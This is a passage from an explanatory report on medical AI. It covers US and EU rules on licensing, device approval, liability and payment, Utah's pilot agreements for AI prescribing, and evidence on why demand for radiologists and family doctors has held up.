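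Mazza and colleagues attribute the shortage of data to ethics rules, the cost of operating rooms and surgeons' time, and the impossibility of repeating an operation just to record it. They also point out that the small instrument-mounted cameras SRT-H relies on often can't be used inside a patient. Their network used only the ordinary surgical camera.

These results may soon be outdated. STAR needed fluorescent marks in 2022, SRT-H worked without them in 2025, and a robot trained on four rabbits was cutting tissue in live animals by September 2026. Larger models and more recordings could well bring similar improvement in the next few years. The shortage of data will probably slow progress on cutting more than on holding tissue, because a robot assistant that loses its grip on the bowel can usually take hold again while the surgeon watches the same screen.

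## Licences, device approval, liability and payment

A program that diagnosed as well as a family doctor could not simply take over the doctor's patients. In the United States, the states decide through licensing laws who may practice medicine, and the FDA decides which software it must review before sale. Courts decide who pays for an injury, and Medicare and private insurers decide which services they will pay for. A company that satisfies one of these institutions still has to deal with the others, and all four start by assuming that a licensed person is responsible for the patient.

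### Who may practice medicine

Every US state bans practicing medicine without a license. Utah's law, as published by Counsel Stack, covers anyone who practices or tries to practice a licensed profession without one. Violators are strictly liable in cases that the state's licensing division brings, so taking care is no defense.

A medical license goes to a person who has finished medical school, trained in a hospital and passed exams, and it covers the whole of medicine. Software can't meet those conditions, and no state offers a smaller license for a single task, such as treating acne. Blood counters and eye-screening software don't need a license because the law treats their results as tests that a licensed clinician orders. Prescribing is harder to fit into that arrangement because, under federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed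 to prescribe it. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI count as such a practitioner if the state authorized it and the FDA had cleared it.

China's 2022 regulations on online medical care prohibit using AI software in place of a doctor and ban automatically generated prescriptions.

### Which software the FDA reviews

The FDA regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine to the states. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but in 2016 Congress exempted some *clinical decision support*, meaning software that advises clinicians. The agency set out how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 6 and replaced on January 29. To escape regulation, software must meet four conditions:

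1. It does not analyze medical images or signals such as an ECG tracing.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A company can therefore avoid FDA review by having its software advise clinicians. The same program would be a device if it gave that advice directly to patients.

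The main change in 2026 concerns software that recommends one course of action instead of a list of options. The FDA still regards this recommendation as a device function, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. For example, software may now suggest a particular antibiotic to a doctor based on symptoms and past prescriptions, or estimate a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack. A program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight, since a doctor would have little time to check it. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), called the new interpretation a major change and noted that the agency had not defined "clinically appropriate".

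The change makes it easier to sell assistive AI but not autonomous AI. It also relies heavily on the doctor's review, which proved to be a weak safeguard in the trials covered in "Whether a doctor should check the AI".

Software that counts as a medical device needs evidence for a stated use. The company behind the autonomous eye test could supply this with a trial of 900 people, because the test has only one use. The maker of a general-purpose LLM would have to choose which of its many possible uses to claim, then test the model for each use it claimed.

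In the European Union, private organizations called notified bodies certify medical devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs certification even if a doctor makes the final decision, so European companies gain less by keeping a doctor involved. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, but that requirement does not yet apply. Oversight does not have to mean reviewing every case, and notified bodies have already certified software that reports normal mammograms and chest X-rays by itself. National rules still determine whether a hospital may use it that way.

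### Who pays when the advice is wrong

A patient who sues a US doctor for malpractice has to show that the care fell below the *standard of care* and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done, not what the best available software would have recommended. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through the consequences in *JAMA* in 2019. Suppose an AI recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. A doctor who follows the advice and harms the patient has departed from the standard of care and may have to pay damages. A doctor who gives the usual dose is probably not liable, even if the higher one would have saved the patient. The safest way to use AI is therefore to confirm what the doctor already planned, which wastes most of the value of an AI that outperforms doctors.

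The standard of care can change, and ordinary people may already expect doctors to listen to AI. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave about 2,000 US adults a written case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care more leniently than those who rejected it. They were no more lenient towards doctors who rejected advice to give nonstandard care than towards those who accepted it.

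Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,300 US adults to read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and was being sued. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| The radiologist's use of AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

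Overruling an AI that turned out to be right raised the risk of losing a lawsuit by 14 to 17 percentage points. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong gave little or no protection, and any difference could easily be due to chance. For brain bleeds, people were much more forgiving of a radiologist who disagreed with the AI if they also learned how often it raised false alarms, which a defense lawyer would presumably tell them.

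The participants read short summaries and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. But radiologists and their insurers still have to guess what a jury would do. A radiologist who worries about being sued has a reason to follow up every flag, including the many false ones, which would reduce the benefit of having a person check.

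Patients can also sue the software's maker, but that is often harder. US courts have not consistently treated software as a product, and a maker can argue that its duty was to inform the doctor, who then made the decision. That defense fails if no doctor was involved, so autonomous AI should move the risk to the company. Since 2019, AMA policy has been that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance.

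The EU is making it easier to sue a product's maker through a directive that member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive explicitly counts software as a product and makes a company liable for a defect even if the company was not careless. It also lets a court presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove one.

#### Doctronic's terms of service

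Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription renewal pilot, used its terms of service to push the risk back to patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, the terms included these clauses:

- The company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice."
- Its services do not create a doctor–patient relationship, which a patient normally needs to prove in a malpractice case.
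- It is not liable for harm from delayed care or from misreading what the software wrote.
- Damages are limited to $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater.

Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A patient who renewed one drug monthly would pay $24 in six months, so they could recover at most $200 for a stroke caused by a wrongly renewed drug.

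The office wrote that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgment that exposes ordinary doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and no longer applying the damages cap or the denial of a doctor–patient relationship to AI renewals. A court might have refused to enforce these terms, but a patient who read them could easily have decided not to sue.

The state's agreement with Doctronic, signed more than six months earlier, preserved patients' right to sue but did not stop the company from asking them to waive it. Officials closed this gap in the next round of contracts. Under Utah's agreement with the acne company Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company's terms may not limit its liability for harm from the AI's output, and the company must show them to the state before the service starts.

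### How fee schedules treat software

Medicare pays doctors from a schedule that gives each service a number of *relative value units* for the clinician's work, the practice's expenses and malpractice insurance. Leaving out regional adjustments, the fee is

$$\text{fee} = (\text{work} + \text{expenses} + \text{malpractice}) \times \text{dollars per unit}$$

About half the fee for a typical office visit pays for the clinician's work. If software does that work without a clinician, that part of the fee is zero. Medicare has also traditionally treated most software as overhead, like rent, instead of as a direct cost of the service. Software could therefore replace the most valuable part of a visit and earn almost nothing under the usual formula.

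Autonomous eye screening was the first service to get around this, when it received its own billing code in 2021 from the American Medical Association (AMA), which owns the code system that US insurers use. Medicare at first left the price to its regional contractors. In 2022 it set a national rate using the expense value of a comparable service, which came to about 1.3 units at $34.61 each, or $45. Private insurers paid more. Wu and colleagues, who counted the claims for the test, found a median negotiated price of about $128.

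The payment rate affects how many tests a clinic must do to cover the cost of a camera. Suppose a camera costs $15,000 and lasts five years, or $3,000 a year, and each test costs $35 in software fees and staff time. If the clinic is paid $45 per test, it makes $10 on each and needs 300 tests a year to cover the camera, which is more than many small practices could do. If it is paid $128, it needs about 33.

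Fee-for-service payment also discourages a clinic from replacing its own visits with software, because the clinic would give up a visit fee for a smaller one or none. An organization that receives a fixed sum per patient has the opposite incentive, because it would keep whatever the software saved. But payment can't be the main obstacle everywhere. England pays family practices mostly by the number of registered patients, and software has not replaced their doctors either.

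Some companies charge patients directly. Doctronic charges $4 for a prescription renewal, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of its physicians, a price listed in its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A company offering a service as cheap as the renewal can do without insurers, but it still needs permission to prescribe.

### Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements

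Utah grants that permission through a *regulatory mitigation agreement*, a contract between a company, the state's AI office and the agency that enforces the relevant rule. For medical pilots, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, allows a company to use AI despite a rule that would otherwise prevent it. The contract must specify limits on use, safeguards, consumer disclosures and reporting requirements. It lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, for three years at most. The office must audit the company and can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

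Under Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division promised not to take action against the company for unlicensed practice as long as it kept to the terms. The agreement does not give the software a licence, and the promise does not bind courts, other states or the federal government. The company also has to cover any claims against the state.

A licensed physician's name still appears on every prescription. The Utah Office of AI Policy tells the public that these physicians carry responsibility and that their licensing standards are "untouched". That is not quite true of Doctronic, because the division promised not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a physician who relies on the AI only as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. An injured patient could still sue that physician, but the physician's license would be safe. The name on the prescription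 satisfies federal law, but from the second phase on, it doesn't mean that a doctor considered the case first.

Because the relief is a contract, officials can change it faster than they could change a law. They have removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from Doctronic's list. They have also raised the requirement for leaving the first phase from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 for each group of drugs.

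The state has also signed agreements with these companies:

- ElizaChat, whose app supports teenagers' mental health. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* reports that the company has 30 days to correct the problem if the app strays into conversations that require a therapist's license.
- Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions from X-rays, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).
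- Legion Health, for prescription refills. The Utah Department of Commerce cited a shortage of mental health providers in most counties.
- August AI, also for refills.
- Expect Fitness, for exercise and care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

The August AI and Expect Fitness pilots had not begun by early October, ASCO AI in Oncology reported.

#### Nolla Health's acne pilot

Nolla's pilot goes further than the refill pilots because the software makes the diagnosis and chooses the first treatment. Adults pay $4.99 a month for an app that scans their face, asks about their medical history and scores the severity of their acne, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). The AI then picks from eight topical drugs. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

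The state requires two physicians to approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them every week. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of the prescriptions once a month. TechSpot's headline, that the AI will work without direct human oversight, is true only from the second stage.

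Nolla can leave the first stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and the software has not missed any of the conditions that should stop it. A hundred prescriptions are a fairly loose test of agreement, because software with a true rate of 90% would still reach 95 out of 100 about 6% of the time. Weekly review is reasonable here because a mistake usually means a few days of dry or irritated skin, but it would be reckless for blood thinners.

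Sara Gerke, now at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions about federal law, which a state can't waive. She asked whether Nolla is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had authorized it. FDA guidance suggests that it is a device. Nolla analyzes photographs for a medical purpose, which puts it outside the exemption for decision-support software, even if people took the photographs on their phones. It is also meant to work without a clinician reviewing its recommendation. The FDA could still choose not to enforce its rules.

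### The case for physician control

In June 2026, the House of Delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that call for AI in health care to be physician-led. Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reported that the policies also oppose letting autonomous or semiautonomous AI substitute for a physician's review, mainly in response to insurers using AI to decide what to cover. The AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), which the association received in March, went further. It proposed model laws to keep AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and to prevent the national federation of medical boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". In August, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI tools augment the practice of medicine and added, "It's an art," according to Advisory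 Board (2026).

Accountability is a better argument from the AMA against letting a machine renew a blood pressure prescription than calling medicine an art, which doesn't explain why a machine shouldn't do it. A doctor can lose a license, has insurance and will probably still be practicing next year, whereas a startup can fail, as Forward did, and leave an injured patient with nobody to collect from. Patients also can't easily judge medical quality, which the economist Kenneth Arrow gave in 1963 as a reason for licensing. Doctronic's original terms are good evidence that companies will try to avoid responsibility if nobody stops them. But Utah's newer contracts require companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves, so companies can be held accountable without a doctor reviewing each case.

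### The case that the rules protect doctors

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that AI could already replace a great many radiologists if regulators allowed it. He had in mind AI reading scans first, with radiologists checking the abnormal ones. Radiologists responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, told the trade publication *Radiology Business* that AI-only readings would immediately harm patients, and called administrators like Katz confidently uninformed.

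Katz and the radiologists each had a point, but about different scans. The evidence comes closest to supporting Katz's idea in breast screening, where a Swedish study found that AI alone caught nearly as many cancers as two radiologists. The obstacle there is a federal law requiring a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, which neither New York nor an FDA clearance could remove. In Danish hospitals, autonomous software could clear only about 8% of chest X-rays, and changing the law would not have helped with the rest. Neither side is neutral, because Katz would save money and radiologists would lose income if he were right.

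The best evidence that licensing can shield doctors from competition comes from nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can do much of a family doctor's work. The AMA has long opposed letting them practice without physician supervision. Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) compared states and found that stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3 to 16%. They found no sign that looser rules affected infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Those measures are too crude to detect small differences in quality, and nurse practitioners have licenses of their own, so these findings are not evidence that software would be equally safe.

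The rules can also harm people who have no doctor. About 22% of adults in Utah lack a primary care provider, according to an estimate in the AI office's memorandum, and all but five of the state's 29 counties have a shortage of primary care physicians, according to Doctronic's proposal. Requiring a physician to approve every renewal protects patients who have a physician but may leave others without their medication.

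One way to tell whether a rule protects patients or doctors is to ask whether a better machine could satisfy it. A company can meet the FDA's requirements with good enough trials, and it can meet a liability rule by buying insurance. A licensing law that only a human can satisfy excludes a program however few errors it makes. Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed in 2025 that regulators license clinical AI much as they license people, with a defined scope of practice, supervised experience and the possibility of losing the license. Utah's staged pilots already work somewhat like this, but the permission expires after three years at most, and the state would have to change its law to make it permanent.

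## Why the demand for clinicians has not fallen

Clinicians may keep their jobs even where the law lets a machine do a task they used to do. The argument for replacement assumes instead that an equally good and cheaper machine displaces them. Radiology is the best place to test this assumption because reading scans suits AI well and, according to Knowable Magazine, radiology accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by early 2026.

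### Hinton's forecast and the ten years since

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and that people should stop training radiologists. He compared them to a coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, 2026).

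Hinton revised the forecast in an email that Lohr reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). He said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI together to interpret most medical images within a few years, which would make radiologists much more efficient. This forecast implies little about employment, because a hospital with more efficient radiologists could employ fewer of them or order more scans.

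The number of US radiologists has grown slowly, rising by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Over the same period, the number per 100,000 Americans rose from 11.1 to 11.5. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% in the nine years after Hinton's forecast, but few hospitals have grown as much.

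The difference between two official counts of radiologist jobs may not reflect a real fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 31,960 jobs in May 2023, and its *Physicians and Surgeons* gives 28,700 for 2025, which is about 10% lower. The two numbers come from different series, and sampling error alone means the first could be anywhere from about 28,700 to 35,200. Medicare's lists are more complete and included 37,482 radiologists in 2023, according to HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055*. The bureau expects radiologist jobs to grow by 3% by 2035, the same as jobs in general.

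Hospitals are training more radiologists too. In the 2026 match, the national system that assigns new doctors to training posts, programs offered new graduates 1,239 posts in diagnostic radiology, up from 1,129 in 2022, and filled 98% of them (AuntMinnie, 2026). But the number of applicants has fallen by 15.5% since 2023, according to APDR, the association of radiology program directors. One Texas radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez she was worried that talk of AI would put students off. Any such effect has not yet left many posts empty.

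Employers are paying more to fill radiology jobs. Radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to a survey by the medical news site Medscape. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a lower figure, a median of $420,860. Average pay rose 48% over the ten years to 2025, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress, but consumer prices rose by roughly a third, so the real gain was modest.

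The recruitment site RadBoard counted 7,469 open radiologist jobs in May 2026. Of these, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days, equal to about 4% of the number of radiologists on Medicare's lists. Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) summarized the finding as a shortage that is real but smaller and more local than people believed. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* reported that 82.4% of the job advertisements didn't mention AI.

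### Where the 36% figure comes from

The usual explanation is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. The Works in Progress essay and many others say that radiologists spend just 36% of their time on it, a figure from Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues' *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (2013). In the autumn of 2012, a trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists at three hospitals around Vancouver (AuntMinnie, *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*). Over 20 working days, reading took 36.4% of their time, preparing and monitoring scans 12.7%, and image-guided procedures, such as biopsies, 10.9% (Health Imaging, *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*).

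The study is small and old, covers one Canadian city, and includes a teaching hospital. A reader of the Works in Progress essay pointed out that the study's total includes meals, personal time, teaching and procedures that many radiologists never do. Leaving out only the procedures raises the share of time spent reading to 41%.

Other estimates of how much time radiologists spend reading scans vary. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology business intelligence for service planning and workforce modelling* (2020) says that reporting may take only 40% of a typical British radiologist's planned hours. AuntMinnie's *Rad assistants can save practices hundreds of noninterpretive task hours* says that other tasks take up to 44% of the day, which would leave at least 56% for reading. Jeff Chang, who used to read 150 to 200 studies on each night shift in emergency radiology, must have spent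 nearly all his time reading.

The other tasks can also be delegated. At the Australian practice in the AuntMinnie article, one administrative assistant took over nearly 680 hours of them in a year. Software could probably do some of the same work, such as phoning a clinic to arrange a follow-up scan.

### How many more scans would keep radiologists as busy

Suppose reading takes a share $s$ of the time a radiologist spends on each case, and AI saves a fraction $r$ of the reading time. The total time per case falls by $s \times r$, and the number of cases has to rise by

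$$\frac{1}{1 - s \times r} - 1$$

to restore the radiologist's hours. If reading is 36% of the time and AI halves it, time per case falls by 18%. Because 1/0.82 is 1.22, a 22% rise in cases brings the hours back to where they were. The table gives the rise needed under other assumptions. The last row is an invented example of a radiologist who does little except read scans from home.

| Share of time spent reading | If AI halves reading time | If AI cuts reading time by 90% |
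|---|---|---|
| 36% | 22% more cases | 48% more cases |
| 56% | 39% more cases | 102% more cases |
| 90% | 82% more cases | 426% more cases |

The formula assumes that a radiologist's other work grows in proportion to the number of cases, which is too generous. Teaching and lunch don't take longer when there are more scans. Reading, preparing scans and procedures take 60 of every 100 hours in the Vancouver figures, and halving the reading time cuts that to about 42. If only these tasks grow with the caseload, cases would have to rise by about 44%, twice as much as in the simple example.

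### What happened when film went digital

Doctors order more scans when scans become quicker and easier to get. In the 1990s hospitals began replacing X-ray film with digital images, which nobody had to develop, carry or look for. *Effect of filmless imaging on the utilization of radiologic services* (Reiner, Siegel and colleagues, 2000) compared a veterans' hospital in Baltimore before and after it made the change. Scans per outpatient visit rose by 21% between 1993 and 1996, almost exactly the increase required in the first example. They rose by 1% at a similar hospital in Philadelphia and fell by 19% at veterans' hospitals nationally.

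Radiologists also worked faster. Reading a CT scan on a screen took 16.2% less time than reading it on film, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study finds radiologists work faster when interpreting soft copy CT*. At Vancouver General Hospital, productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the switch, and the hospital laid off no radiologists. Across the United States, scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Better scanners account for some of that increase, but faster reports also gave doctors more reason to order scans. The typical wait for an X-ray report on an emergency patient fell from 76 hours to 38.

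AI may have a weaker effect on demand than digital images did, because a quicker reading lowers only part of the cost of a scan. The interpretation fee is usually the smaller part of what Medicare pays for a CT or MRI, and a scan still needs a machine and a technologist to run it. A quicker reading may not get the patient the result sooner if the scan spends days in a queue.

### Has AI already increased demand?

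Radiologists haven't become noticeably faster, so the Works in Progress essay overstates AI's effect when it concludes that better machines have made them busier. *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*, in Radiology Business, describes a study of 46 million scans at about 170 US sites. Between 2018 and early 2024, the number of scans rose by about 31% and the number of radiologists by nearly 24%, while the average radiologist went from reading 49.1 scans a day to 49.4.

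For Medicare outpatients, the time between a scan and its interpretation rose by 177% from 2014 to 2024, with nearly all of the increase after 2021, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). Longer waits should discourage doctors from ordering scans, so something other than faster results must have increased orders. Issue Number One, published by the City University of New York's journalism school, lists an aging population, emergency doctors' use of scans as a shortcut, and fear of lawsuits as reasons.

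AI has probably saved too little time so far to reduce demand for clinicians. About 30% of US radiologists used it routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One. One of them, Andrew Moriarity, said that checking its output gives him more decisions to make. A headline in Radiology Business' *NY Times explores whether AI will render rads obsolete* (2025) put the gain from AI in real use at 40%. It probably refers to a Northwestern Medicine study of AI-drafted X-ray reports, in which the average gain was 15.5% and only some radiologists reached 40%. A 15% gain on X-rays would still be useful, but few hospitals had such tools by 2024.

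The past decade therefore shows little about what happens when a machine actually takes over the reading, but it is evidence against the prediction that hospitals would stop hiring as soon as the software scored well on tests.

### When extra demand would not be enough

Demand could grow too slowly to make up for the time AI saves. The American College of Radiology reports projections that scans will grow by 17% (MRI) to 25% (CT) by 2055. If AI halved reading times within five years, growth on that scale could take most of three decades to reach the 22% needed in the simple example. At the pace in the 170-site study, it would take four to five years. The projections assume current patterns of use and leave out any extra scans that faster reading would prompt, while the 170-site study includes the rebound after the pandemic. Growth somewhere between the two seems most likely.

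Payers could also hold demand down by refusing to fund scans they consider unnecessary, so cheaper reading doesn't guarantee that more scans will be read. According to an article from the American College of Radiology, the growth in imaging is unsustainable and partly due to unnecessary scans.

AI could also take over most of a clinician's tasks instead of just one. In the bottom two rows of the table's right-hand column, cases would have to more than double to keep demand for clinicians from falling, but scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals were going digital. Something similar happened to bank tellers. The economist James Bessen showed that US banks employed more tellers for decades after cash machines arrived, because each branch needed fewer tellers and banks opened more branches. After about 2010, customers started doing most of their banking by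 phone, and the number of tellers fell by more than a third. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, who studied the equivalent point for radiology, told RSNA that he expects it to come when AI can handle the range of tasks a senior trainee does. He said it hadn't come yet.

The third possibility is that payers stop requiring a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading, which is one of the obstacles to Mitchell Katz's idea of letting AI read scans first. Without such rules, radiologists would lose the easiest scans, which are also the quickest to read, so their hours would fall by a smaller percentage than their number of scans. The 44% reduction in readings in Sweden's MASAI trial is a better guide to how much work a health system can save when it decides that one doctor is enough.

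### Family doctors are scarce for a different reason

Radiology has more people wanting to train than it has posts, while family medicine has fewer. The 2026 match filled only 83.6% of family medicine posts and left 899 empty, according to HCN's *Match Day 2026 Sets Records, but Key Specialties See Fill Rates Drop* (2026). Across all specialties, more than 93% of posts were filled, according to NRMP (2026), which runs the match. Pay is an obvious reason for the difference. The median family doctor earned $244,180 in May 2025, and the median radiologist earned 72% more.

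The federal health workforce agency projected in December 2025 that the United States will have 88% of the doctors it needs in 2038. The American College of Radiology puts the shortfall at 158,990 doctors, while Becker's puts it at about 141,000 for the same year. Such projections generally assume that doctors will keep working much as they do now, so they aren't evidence that AI won't reduce the need for doctors.

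Patients need far more primary care than they get. Justin Porter and colleagues (2022) estimated that a doctor would need 26.7 hours a day to give 2,500 adults all the care that US guidelines recommend, including 14.1 hours for prevention, such as screening and advice, and 3.2 hours for paperwork. With nurses and other staff sharing the work, the doctor would still need 9.3 hours a day. Guidelines may well recommend more care than patients would want. But if a machine took over a quarter of a family doctor's work, the doctor could easily fill the time with care that patients now miss.

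Unmet need for care doesn't protect doctors' jobs from a machine that treats patients by itself. If a patient who can't get an appointment starts using an AI service that works, some of that need is met without adding to any doctor's work. Unmet need therefore delays displacement more when AI is used inside the doctor's clinic than when it is used outside it.

### AI that writes the notes

AI has entered record-keeping faster than any other part of a family doctor's work. Brian Arndt and colleagues (2017) found from computer logs that 142 family doctors in Wisconsin spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour working day in the electronic record. AI note-taking software, often called an *ambient scribe*, listens to the visit and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs.

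Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) ran one of the first randomized trials of AI scribes, at the University of California, Los Angeles. They assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or no scribe, and measured how long the doctors spent writing each note over two months. Nabla users cut their time by 9.5% relative to the no-scribe group (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users cut theirs by 1.7%, a difference that chance could explain. For a note that takes five minutes, a 9.5% cut saves about half a minute, or about ten minutes over a day of 20 patients.

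The doctors used the software in only about 30% of their visits, so it probably saved more time in the visits where they used it. Two months is also a short time to learn a new way of working.

Majid Afshar and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in a trial at the University of Wisconsin, which randomized when each of 66 clinicians started using an AI scribe made by Abridge. The clinicians spent about 30 minutes less a day on documentation, and their burnout scores improved. The two trials' results may differ because of the product, how often people used it, or who volunteered.

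Half an hour a day is valuable to a tired doctor, but it is about 2% of the 26.7 hours in Porter's estimate. A doctor could use it to see one more patient, go home on time or do more of the work that hospitals undervalue, according to the doorman argument. If each of the country's 114,300 family doctors added one visit to a day of 20, the extra visits would equal the work of about 5,700 more doctors. This is only an upper guess at what AI scribes could add, because the trials measured time, not visits. The jobs most at risk are those of human scribes, whom some clinics pay to sit in on visits and type.

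### Is it too early to tell?

Employment may also have held up because medicine changes slowly. Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so the number starting work in 2026 reflects choices students made around 2020. Hospitals can take a year or more to choose, test and install software. Most of the impressive test results come from models that date from 2024 or later, which could not have affected a count of radiologists from 2022 or 2023.

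Limits on entry are a more doubtful part of this explanation. An RSNA article blames a lack of federally funded training posts, which it says have stayed nearly flat for 30 years, but the number of radiology posts has risen by a third since 2010. The share of radiologists who quit each year also rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology, although AuntMinnie's *Attrition isn’t to blame for radiologist shortage in U.S* reports that radiologists still leave less often than other clinicians. In family medicine, limits on entry explain almost nothing, because hundreds of posts are empty.

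Employment is a poor measure of demand during a shortage. As long as hospitals want more radiologists than exist, the number at work depends on how many have trained, and demand could fall by several percent before anyone lost a job. The first signs of a fall would be fewer long-open vacancies, slower pay growth and shorter waits for results. None of these had appeared in the latest figures, which run to 2024 for waits, 2025 for pay and May 2026 for vacancies. Even these signs could mislead, because the job market swung between fears of oversupply and shortage long before AI, according to *The U.S. Radiologist Workforce* (2025).

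Researchers could get better evidence from hospitals that adopt the same AI at different times by comparing scans read per hour, scans ordered and radiologists hired before and after each adoption. If the economic explanation is right, reading gets faster, doctors order more scans and hiring continues. If slow adoption has been protecting jobs, reading gets faster and hiring drops. If reading doesn't get faster, the software isn't yet doing enough of the work to test either explanation. Individual radiologists can also differ from the average. In the 170-site study, the busiest quarter of radiologists read about 31% more scans a day in 2024 than in 2018, and it would help to know whether they had better software.

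Companies that read scans remotely for many hospitals would be the most informative place to look. Their radiologists spend almost all their time reading scans, so they are close to the bottom row of the table, where halving the reading time would require 82% more scans to keep everyone busy.
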